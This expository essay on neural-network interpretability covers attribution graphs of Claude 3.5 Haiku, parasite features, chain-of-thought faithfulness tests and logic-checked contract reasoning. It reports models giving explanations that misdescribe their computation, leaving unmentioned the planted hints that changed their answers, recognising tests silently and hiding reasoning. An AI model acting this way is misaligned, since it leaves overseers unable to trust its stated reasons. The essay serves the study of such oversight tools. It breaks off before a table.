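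Suppose the first value is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", the second is −1 for both, and the model writes "are" if the second value is above 0. Gender has no effect on the verb. Now rotate by 45 degrees, so that one of the new values is proportional to the sum of the two. The sum is −4 for the man and 2 for the woman. Copying the woman's sum into the man's run adds 6, and rotating back divides this equally between the two original values:

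(−3, −1) → (0, 2).

The second value is now above 0, so the model writes "the man … are". The swap produces the output the absurd rule predicts, but through a connection that exists only in the rotation. Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They prove that a linear mapping can always create one if the network has both kinds of value and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers pure rotations.

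In experiments on a Pythia model, rotations alone enforced the absurd rule only weakly, while a slightly more flexible mapping that also stretches and skews two of the rotated values enforced it strongly.

Nobody would believe that rule, but researchers had seriously proposed the one used in the second experiment. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a ten, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If a language model has a variable for the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 gets over 99% of such sums right. Earlier researchers had looked for the carry using rotations and failed to find it, but the second experiment, using the slightly more flexible mapping, found something that passed the test.

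Two further checks suggested that it was a parasite. In the first, the researchers moved the model's internal state around the plane that the mapping had found and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For a genuine feature, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, ordinary inputs already lie in the region that produces their output. In the second check, they deleted the plane, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting a random plane left accuracy at about 99.1%.

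The model can evidently add without that plane. The deletion isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and Llama may still represent the carry in a non-linear way. But together the checks are strong evidence against the variable the search found, which a researcher looking only at the swap score would have reported as a discovery.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

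Other researchers study how well a network organises what it represents. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. Each unit in the network also has a value at every point, and plotting those values gives a picture for that unit.

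The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from sets of random variations. To make the second, the researchers gave the same arrangement of units random weights and trained it in the usual way until it reproduced the skull.

The two networks produce identical-looking pictures in very different ways. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. A single unit can provide it by giving the same output at equal distances left and right of the centre, so the network builds both halves of the face from the same information. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, the two halves don't match in any layer before the output, and changing a weight warps the skull in ways with no obvious meaning.

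Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is *fractured* because the network splits one idea, such as the shape of an eye, into unconnected pieces, and *entangled* because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, including in large models. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each idea occurs once and can be varied separately.

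*h*₁ and *h*₂ in the "*p* and *q*" network looked muddled until one rotated them, so the trained skull network might also just need the right rotation. Kumar and colleagues examined other combinations of its units and also changed its weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how one divides up the units. The trained network's skull was still distorted, while the bred skull still varied in sensible ways.

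The comparison is striking, but it covers only a few small pictures. Picbreeder's users may also have favoured networks whose variations looked good, which would reward the property that the researchers later measured. The evidence for large models is much thinner. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese each time. That fits with separate adding mechanisms for different objects, though six trials can't rule out other explanations. The equality network also learned by conventional training, but its two facts were separable.

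The difference should matter most when a network has to learn something new. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes how researchers repeatedly retrained bred networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple on changing versions of their pictures. As a control, they painted an arbitrary X on one side of the skull. That change doesn't fit the structure of either kind of network, so they expected both to forget.

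A swap test might not reveal fracture. In the equality network, it shows that the later layers use a value for "*a* equals *b*". The earlier computation could still produce that value through one mechanism for some objects and an unrelated one for others.

### What a passed test supports

For the equality network, a careful claim would be that, on objects like those tested, one set of rotated values in the first layer acts as the answer to "does *a* equal *b*?" and another set does the same for *c* and *d*. Several results support this besides the score of 100%. The mapping was only a rotation, similar searches failed on small random networks, one rival procedure scored close to chance, and the first value didn't break down into the objects themselves. For Llama's carry, only the swap score supported a similar claim.

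A score below 100% may mean that the network only approximates the procedure. Griffiths and colleagues expect most networks to fall between implementing a symbolic system and working so differently that symbols don't help explain them. Suppose an equality network treats one unusual pair of different objects as equal and so gives a wrong answer. Adding that exception to the procedure would describe the network exactly. But Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the simpler procedure may explain more, because it lets us say that the network has *mis*represented the pair. The mistake is then a false intermediate fact, and the step that follows from it is still correct, as when a doctor reasons correctly from a wrong test result.

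If the test and the follow-up checks hold up, "*a* equals *b*, but *c* differs from *d*" is a faithful explanation of why the network answered false. Given the definition of the task, it is also a good reason for the answer. That definition is the principle here, and the experiments provide no evidence that the network contains it. The researchers built it into the training examples, so anyone who wants to know why the two facts should match would have to ask them.

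## A language model's medical diagnosis, traced from the inside

The researchers who tested the equality network knew which two facts to look for. Nobody knows in advance which facts to look for in a large language model, a network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method for finding candidate steps in a model's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, answered a medical question. Anthropic has since replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku with far more capable models, which may work differently.

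### Building a readable stand-in

Most units in a language model respond to several unrelated things. One likely cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units. For example, two units can represent three concepts as the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, the pattern across both units identifies it, but neither unit has a meaning of its own. If two are present, their patterns add up and are harder to separate. Superposition works because few of the concepts a model has learned are relevant to any one piece of text.

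Anthropic's method takes advantage of this. A language model alternates between attention stages, which move information from one token to another, and stages called MLPs, which process the information at each token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLPs using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Training reduces the total

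Σ ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + *λ* Σ tanh(*c* · *w* · *a*).

Here *y* is the output of an MLP and *ŷ* is the transcoder's copy of it, so the squared term penalises inaccurate copies. In the other term, *a* is a feature's activity, *w* is the size of its outgoing weights, and the engineer chooses *λ* and *c*. The tanh function is 0 for an inactive feature and levels off near 1 for a strongly active one, so this term roughly counts the active features. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and many respond to something a person can recognise.

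Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model that copies the original imperfectly. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy ones.

To study one prompt, they build an attribution graph:

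1. They run the prompt through the original model and record where its attention stages look.
2. They run the replacement model with attention fixed to that record, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's. The replacement now gives exactly the original's output for this prompt.
3. They make a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each correction and each likely next token.
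4. They link the nodes. The strength of a link is the activity of the node it starts from, multiplied by a weight.
5. They prune the weak nodes and links. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph accounts for.
6. They read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label it, and group features that seem to do the same job.

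Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature for pregnancy has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a feature for some disease, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. High blood pressure contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and headache contributes 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The disease feature receives a total of 3.0, two-thirds of it from pregnancy.

The graph resembles EL's dependency records, but EL stored those as it reasoned, and each one named a law. An attribution graph is reconstructed afterward, and its links show how strong each influence is but not the reason for it. The replacement model can also match the original model's output without reaching it in the same way. Researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model, usually by suppressing a group of features to see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

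### A diagnosis the prompt never names

The medical prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The prompt ends with the question of which one other symptom to check for.

Haiku's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt doesn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but the graph included features that respond most strongly to that word, and others that respond to discussions of the condition or its symptoms.

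| Stage | What the features respond to |
|---|---|
| Findings | Pregnancy, pain in the upper right abdomen, headache, high blood pressure, abnormal liver tests |
| Possible diagnoses | Preeclampsia; disorders of the bile system, such as an inflamed gallbladder |
| Further symptoms | Visual problems, protein in the urine |
| Answer | "visual disturbances" |

The findings activated the features for both diagnoses, but activated the preeclampsia features more strongly. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms, which promoted the answer. Pregnancy was by far the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contributed much less.

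Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for other preeclampsia symptoms became inactive, and the most likely answer changed to "decreased appetite", a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that the diagnosis helped to produce the original answer. If Haiku had gone straight from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances", suppressing the diagnosis would have made no difference. The new answer also came from the rival diagnosis already in the graph, which is harder to explain as general damage from the intervention.

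These stages look like knowledge layers. "High blood pressure" is a qualitative value for 162/98, and the diagnosis accounts for several findings together. But the published diagram contains no principle. It has no step for how preeclampsia affects a patient's sight, just as MYCIN's Rule 543 had no step between steroids and *E. coli*. A doctor can supply the missing physiology to explain why the question about vision is medically sensible, but the experiment gives no evidence that Haiku used that physiology.

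The strategy behind the question is also unclear. NEOMYCIN asked Mike's doctor about focal signs because a stored rule called for a question that separates two diagnoses. Haiku may have simply named another symptom of the leading diagnosis. "Decreased appetite" fits that pattern too. In another of the paper's cases, a 45-year-old man has become tired and breathless over a month and has swollen ankles. Haiku asked about chest pain, which is an excellent way to tell heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. The graph contained features for both conditions, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Haiku was comparing them. Hardly any of the man's symptoms fed into the features for a blockage.

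In its rationale for the question about vision, Haiku also wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia and that visual disturbances could mean the disease was becoming severe. The graph supports the part about preeclampsia, but it doesn't show that the risk of severe disease influenced the choice of question.

Lindsey and colleagues call this a single brief case study with textbook symptoms, and warn against relying on such tools in place of medical experts. Their other graphs were less clear-cut. In the case of a woman with a sudden severe headache, Haiku's question about a stiff neck came mainly from features for bleeding around the brain. Features for meningitis were also active, though meningitis was unlikely. The researchers concluded that Haiku used many rules of thumb in parallel, some more medically sound than others.

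### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A geography example shows parallel routes more clearly. Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features that promote naming a capital to promote "Austin".

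The interventions fit this account. Suppressing the Dallas features made Haiku output other state capitals, while suppressing the group of features that promotes capitals made it output something other than a capital. The researchers also ran the prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and found features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, much as in an interchange intervention, Haiku output "Sacramento".

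However, the graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, presumably because the two cities appear together often enough in text for the model to have learned the association. So Haiku used a layer of facts about states and also bypassed it in the same computation. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" describes only part of how the model produced the answer.

The shortcut does no harm here because both routes lead to the right city, but it would matter if the facts changed. If Texas moved its capital to Houston and an engineer corrected the model's link from Texas to its capital, the shortcut would still promote Austin. The engineer could not tell this from the two-step explanation. A compiled table has the same weakness when nobody has recorded where its entries came from.

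Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, later used open models to reproduce much of Anthropic's work. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Haiku, also had both the step through Texas and the shortcut.

### Adding 36 and 59

Schoolchildren add 36 and 59 by adding the ones to get 15, writing 5, carrying 1 and adding the tens. Haiku got the right answer, 95, by another method. One group of features estimated the sum as near 92. Another responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promoted answers ending in 5. Haiku needed both groups to determine the answer.

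The method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart and the right one is then the nearest. Here the estimate, 92, is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. An observer can justify the method this way, but nothing in the graph suggests that Haiku represents this argument.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same estimates and last-digit features as before. The reply correctly proves that 36 + 59 is 95 but misdescribes how Haiku worked it out. Cross's air traffic planner similarly justified a climb with equations it had not used to choose that climb. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a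 separate process. Other kinds of test are needed to find out whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted more generally.

Haiku also uses the last-digit features in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, so they are more than a memorised fact about one sum. The same feature was active when Haiku completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, so the volume appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

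However, the transcoder may be part of the reason the model appears to use a lookup table. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that attribution graphs of addition don't recover this arrangement. A transcoder is trained to preserve information, not geometry, so it can break one smooth structure into many separate entries. They also note that each graph traces a single prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but researchers have to compare many graphs to learn how it adds any two numbers.

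### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even they capture only a small part of what the model did. The preeclampsia case therefore does not show that most of Haiku's medical answers would yield such an orderly diagram.

Some of the loss comes from the corrections, usually called error nodes. They make the replacement model's output match the original model's, but nobody can interpret them. No links lead into them either, so an important route that passes through an error node can't be traced back any further. In their work on open models, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues often found so many error nodes that they couldn't trace the important routes.

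The method also doesn't explain attention, which it fixes in advance. A graph can therefore show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in several languages, the features for opposites seem to have worked partly by changing what the model attended to, and the graph doesn't include that step.

The labels and groups depend on human judgement. The "preeclampsia" label in the diagram covers features that respond to somewhat different things, and a researcher decided to group them. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results, but the labels could still be wrong.

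A later experiment shows how easily a feature's label can mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model named the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and promoted green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern the codes that web designers use for colours. When the question asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

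The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature per group affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to matter. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it had only examples of text that activated each feature. It scored 0.381 when it also had the later features that each one influences, and 0.355 with all the available information. So examples of what activates a feature, which are the usual basis for its label, are barely better than guessing for working out what the feature does. The researchers chose these groups to be hard, but an attribution graph contains many features that look alike.

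### Ordinary neurons and automatic labels

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and reproduce the MLPs' outputs imperfectly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could sometimes do without transcoders and trace computations through the ordinary units, or neurons, of Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier attempts had mostly measured the MLPs' outputs, after the neurons' signals had been mixed. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before that mixing and used a better method to estimate each one's influence.

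Their main test was grammar. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers kept a chosen set of neurons, replaced the activity of all the others with its average, and calculated

score = (preference with the set − preference with nothing) ÷ (preference with the whole model − preference with nothing).

If the preference is 5 for the whole model, 1 with nothing kept and 4.8 with only the set kept, the score is (4.8 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.95. The researchers also removed the set and kept everything else, which should give a score near 0. A set of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures. It is reassuring that the two tests agree here, because they are versions of the removal tests that gave opposite results for the tank's pair of depth sensors.

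For the Dallas question, the researchers used the method to find 257 influential neurons in a version of Llama trained for conversation. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, similar to those in Haiku. Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the answer in the expected way. Changing the sixth, for the concept of a state, didn't change the top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, they could switch the answer from the capital to the state by adjusting a single neuron.

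This weakens the case that superposition makes single neurons useless for explanation, but it doesn't make them easy to interpret. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". The 23 neurons were also selected from 257, so people still did much of the interpreting.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated that work in *ADAG*. Their system groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the prompt and push the answer in the same direction. A language model then describes each group. Another model reads the description and predicts which words will activate the group, or which answers the group will promote. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values. On eight groups from the Dallas question, a human expert and the language model scored about the same for describing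 what activates a group (0.78 and 0.77), but the language model scored higher for describing a group's effects (0.81 against 0.65).

The system then found its own groups for the Dallas question. Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Austin was still the most likely answer, as we would expect if other routes also led to it. Removing most of the other groups one at a time made little difference.

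In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a simpler method, giving GPT-5 mini a list of feature descriptions and asking it to sort them into groups. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate state or country. It overlooked the relevant features in two of the other three, and the pruned graph for the third contained none. Annotating a small graph cost about 5 cents and a large one about 60 cents, while the same work takes a researcher one to two hours.

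At that price, researchers can look for surprises instead of checking expected results. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had another model choose ten for review, and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it had apparently represented the river before naming it.

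The system worked less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to describe how the model added. Questions about capitals are an easy test because anyone who reads the prompt can guess that a state should be involved. A language model that labels a group "Texas" may be making the same guess. The intervention results are better evidence because amplifying the groups the system found made the right answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely.

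### Reading internal states as words

Other recent methods translate a model's internal state into words without building a graph. The motive, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that an expert still has to interpret the output of attribution graphs and similar tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an internal state in writing and the other to reconstruct the state from that description alone, and rewarded accurate reconstruction.

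The descriptions became more informative during training, and in tests on Claude Opus 4.6 they showed that the model represented some situations as tests without saying so in its answers. But the reward depends only on whether the second copy can recover the state, so a description could carry useful information in its phrasing even if its plain meaning was wrong. A concept bottleneck model can encode extra information in the decimals of its "red wings" score for the same reason. The researchers therefore checked their main findings by other methods.

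Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a small set of internal patterns in Claude, called the J-space, that each correspond to a word the model may never write. Several kinds of reasoning use the same pattern, which is the property most relevant to justification. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes experiments in which replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the number of legs in Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency. When the researchers suppressed the whole set, Claude still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions, but it could no longer make multi-step inferences.

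That looks more like a knowledge layer than anything in the Dallas graph. Bobrow and colleagues saw using one body of knowledge for several purposes as a mark of a deep system, and here a single change alters four different conclusions. But the patterns stand for concepts, and a concept such as "France" is not a principle. The experiments show that Claude draws conclusions from the concept, but they don't show what general statement, if any, connects it to those conclusions.

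Anthropic's interpretability team used to try to break models down completely into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so its output reveals less about how it reached an answer.

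### Whether a graph can justify trust

A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a language model has to decide whether to rely on it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that the model's test scores can't settle this, because a model could score 95% through shortcuts that fail on an unusual patient. They cite a model that classified film reviews accurately by using the names of actors, and often reversed its classification when researchers changed the name. The doctor could check the model's record on similar patients, but which patients are similar depends on what disease this one has.

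Queloz and Beckmann conclude that one has to look at how the model produced the answer. For the preeclampsia case, they compare a direct route from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances" with an indirect route through the disease. The indirect route matches the medical facts, since preeclampsia connects the findings to the further symptoms. The graph shows that Haiku used the indirect route, and the suppression experiment confirms that this route affected the answer. They hold that this can support local trust, which is trust in this type of diagnosis for this type of case.

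Trusting the model more broadly would require a mechanism that doesn't depend on particular facts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found an example in Llama, which uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later stages turn 14 into February. If the model reliably uses this mechanism, a correct answer about months is some evidence that it can also handle hours and weekdays. The links between preeclampsia and its symptoms provide no such evidence that the model can diagnose kidney stones.

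The parallel routes in the Dallas and addition examples complicate any such argument. Queloz and Beckmann call this condition polyphony. They warn against concluding that a model lacks understanding whenever a known good mechanism is inactive. In GPT-2, twenty searches for the mechanism behind one task found several that each sufficed and had little in common. They also warn against dismissing an answer because a crude rule contributed to it. In the addition example, "near 92" gives the right sum when combined with the last digit. They judge a model by whether it has some sound mechanism, whether the case activates that mechanism correctly, and whether it controls the answer.

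One objection is that the evidence comes from small or outdated models, and nobody can fully trace the largest ones. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a doctor needs only enough evidence about one kind of task, not a complete account of the model. That is reasonable in principle, but in practice the doctor would need a graph of the particular patient's case, and by Anthropic's figures, about three in four graphs would not help.

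The argument is strongest against the worry that Haiku produced "visual disturbances" by word association, without representing any disease. The experiment makes that unlikely for this prompt. It doesn't rule out weaker shortcuts operating alongside the diagnosis, and it can't show that the medical reasoning is correct, which still has to be checked with a doctor or a textbook. Generalizing from one prompt to a "type of case" is also harder than it looks, because a single graph doesn't show which details of the prompt could change without changing how the model reaches its answer.

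In the graph, pregnancy contributed far more to the diagnosis than blood pressure did, yet pregnant women also get gallbladder disease. This suggests giving the model the same patient with a blood pressure of 110/70 to see whether it still produces a question about her vision. If it does, a doctor should be wary of its advice about other pregnant patients, even if the route through preeclampsia looked sensible in the original case.

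## Language models that write out their argument, in prose and in logic

A doctor without an attribution graph can still read what the model writes. Many language models now write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary prose, before they answer. It often looks like a justification, because it moves from facts and principles to a conclusion. But a model can write a correct proof that misdescribes how it got the answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 + 59, so researchers have looked for ways to test written reasoning on many questions at once.

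### Planting a hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used a simple test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It works like this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers B.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to D.
3. If the answer changes to D, treat the hint as the cause.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

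The score is

faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all changed answers).

If hints change 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges them in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25%. Measuring this doesn't require looking inside the network, because the experimenter supplied the hint and so knows one cause of the answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives the 2025 rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong link to size. They also depended on the hint:

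| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, nearly double its earlier rate. Young's hints were more explicit and a different judge scored the reasoning, so the increase probably doesn't reflect an improvement in the model.

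Measured faithfulness depends on the scoring method. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same cases in three ways. A keyword search gave a rate of 74.4%, the search followed by a panel of language models gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. For the professor hint, the keyword search gave 96.8% and Claude only 53.9%. Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the search only looked for a mention. A model might write "the professor favours D, but let me work it out" and then argue for D from the chemistry. The search would count that as an acknowledgement, even though the text gives the chemistry as the reason.

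Someone who reads only the final answer learns even less. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked each model to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons. Several newer commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning. This makes the test harder to interpret because a summary can omit a hint that the full text mentioned.

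### Comparing the text with the computation

The hint test can only detect a cause that the experimenter planted. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for checking a model's reasoning on any question by comparing each written sentence with the internal computation behind it.

Tracing every token would take too long, so the method first picks a few from each sentence. It looks for tokens where the model was uncertain, which it measures by entropy:

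*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each possible next token. Measured in bits, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1, while a 99% favourite and one rival give only 0.08. The method then replaces each candidate token and lets the model finish the sentence again. If the meaning of the sentence changes, or the model's later predictions do, the token was important.

For the chosen tokens, the method builds a small attribution graph and compresses it into a list of numbers. It makes a second list by averaging the model's internal state over the whole sentence. It then links the lists from successive sentences into two networks, one for the traced computation and one for the displayed reasoning. The more the two networks differ, the more likely the method is to classify the reasoning as unfaithful.

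Shen and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on four sets of labelled examples. A doctor might use the score to decide which explanations to distrust, but it doesn't identify the real reason for an answer. The method also represents the displayed text with numbers from the model's own internal state, which may differ from what a reader would take the text to mean.

### When the stated reasons are good anyway

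Unfaithful reasoning can still justify a decision well, as the physics does in Cross's air traffic planner. Mathematicians often guess a theorem from a few examples and prove it later, and nobody rejects the proof for that reason.

The hint test partly supports this view. Young's hints always pointed to an answer marked as wrong, so any argument for the hinted answer must contain a false statement or a bad step, except in the few cases where the answer key was mistaken. An expert could find the flaw without knowing about the hint. Someone who can't check the chemistry has to rely on the model, and would want to know that it changed its answer after reading a professor's opinion.

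A correct argument for one answer is also weak evidence about the system's next answer. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) says that a system memorises if its description has to grow as it covers more questions, and that it knows a subject if one fixed mechanism covers an unlimited range of them. If someone printed a correct proof beside every entry in a table of sums, the proofs would justify those entries but wouldn't give the table a way to add any other numbers.

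An unfaithful argument therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it, and a program can do some of the checking if the argument is written in logic.

### A duty to return materials

Formalisation means translating ordinary language into a logical language that a program can check. A language model can write the formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that works out whether they can all be true together. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on confidentiality agreements. Gilpin, who designed the self-driving car monitors, co-wrote the paper.

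The solver receives a contract clause *P* and a claim *H*, and gives one of three verdicts:

- **Entailment:** *P* and not-*H* can't both be true.
- **Contradiction:** *P* and *H* can't both be true.
- **Neutral:** neither of these holds.

One clause obliges each party to return all materials if the other asks for them. The claim is that a party who received confidential information may keep some of it, even after the return or destruction of that information. Most people would probably say that the clause forbids this. A simplified proof shows what else they would be assuming:

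| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If asked, the party must return all the materials | Contract |
| 2 | The other party has asked | Assumption |
| 3 | The party must return all the materials | 1, 2 |
| 4 | If an action is a duty, not doing it is not permitted | Principle about duties |
| 5 | Keeping any confidential information means not returning all the materials | Assumption |
| 6 | The party may not keep any confidential information | 3, 4, 5 |

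Line 2 is a fact about the case that somebody can look up, while line 5 is the assumption that people are likely to overlook. A party could return every document and still have a photocopy or notes made from the originals. If the contract doesn't count these as "materials", line 5 is false. Without line 5, the solver can find a consistent situation in which the clause holds and the party may keep a copy, so the strict verdict is neutral. For another clause in the study, which explicitly covers copies and electronic files, the researchers label the same claim a contradiction.

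The language models were prompted to write out such assumptions because a solver can use only what is in the formulas. For the shorter clause, a model added permissions, duties to return things and survival clauses (terms that outlast the agreement) that had no basis in the text. The solver applies these invented duties in the same way as duties from the contract.

### Principles built into the logic

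Line 4 of the proof is a principle, and whether anyone has to write it down depends on the logic. Ordinary first-order logic describes objects and their properties and has no built-in notion of duty, so line 4 would be an extra premise. A logic called KD has a symbol O for "obligatory" and defines P, "permitted", by

P*φ* = ¬O¬*φ*.

An action is permitted if there is no duty to refrain from it, so if returning the materials is a duty, failing to return them is not permitted. KD also contains the axiom O*φ* → P*φ*, which makes every duty permissible.

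*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) compared four logics on 103 problems, many of them from medical ethics. The 2024 model GPT-4o produced valid explanations for the most problems, 77.67%, when it used the logic KD. It produced far fewer with first-order logic, though that logic did best on common-sense reasoning. An engineer who picks a logic therefore also picks some of the principles in the top knowledge layer, and a user who disagrees with one of them won't find it among the premises.

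In one of the problems, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. According to the explanation, the refusal is not an autonomous choice, so respect for autonomy gives no reason against treatment, while the patient's welfare is still a reason for it. The theorem prover, a program that looks for a formal proof, could not prove the conclusion that one ought to treat the patient, because the explanation did not connect the invalid refusal to a duty to treat. The premise that a doctor ought to give a beneficial treatment when no valid objection remains would supply this link.

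The failed proof is informative because many readers would supply that principle without noticing. The language model then revises its explanation and tries again, up to three times. But the prover accepts any consistent premise that completes the proof, so the success rate doesn't show that the added premises are true.

### Accurate answers and valid ones

Wang and colleagues relabeled an existing set of contract questions whose labels reflected ordinary legal interpretation. Under the strict definitions, they changed 89 labels to neutral and only 18 from neutral to something else. Many sound legal readings evidently depend on something the contract does not state. Deciding what a clause strictly implies is hard for people too, as the two annotators agreed on 81% of the examples.

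The researchers then compared three ways of answering. The model could answer directly from the text. It could translate the text into formulas and report what a solver would conclude. Or the researchers could run the solver on those formulas. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, judged by the strict labels:
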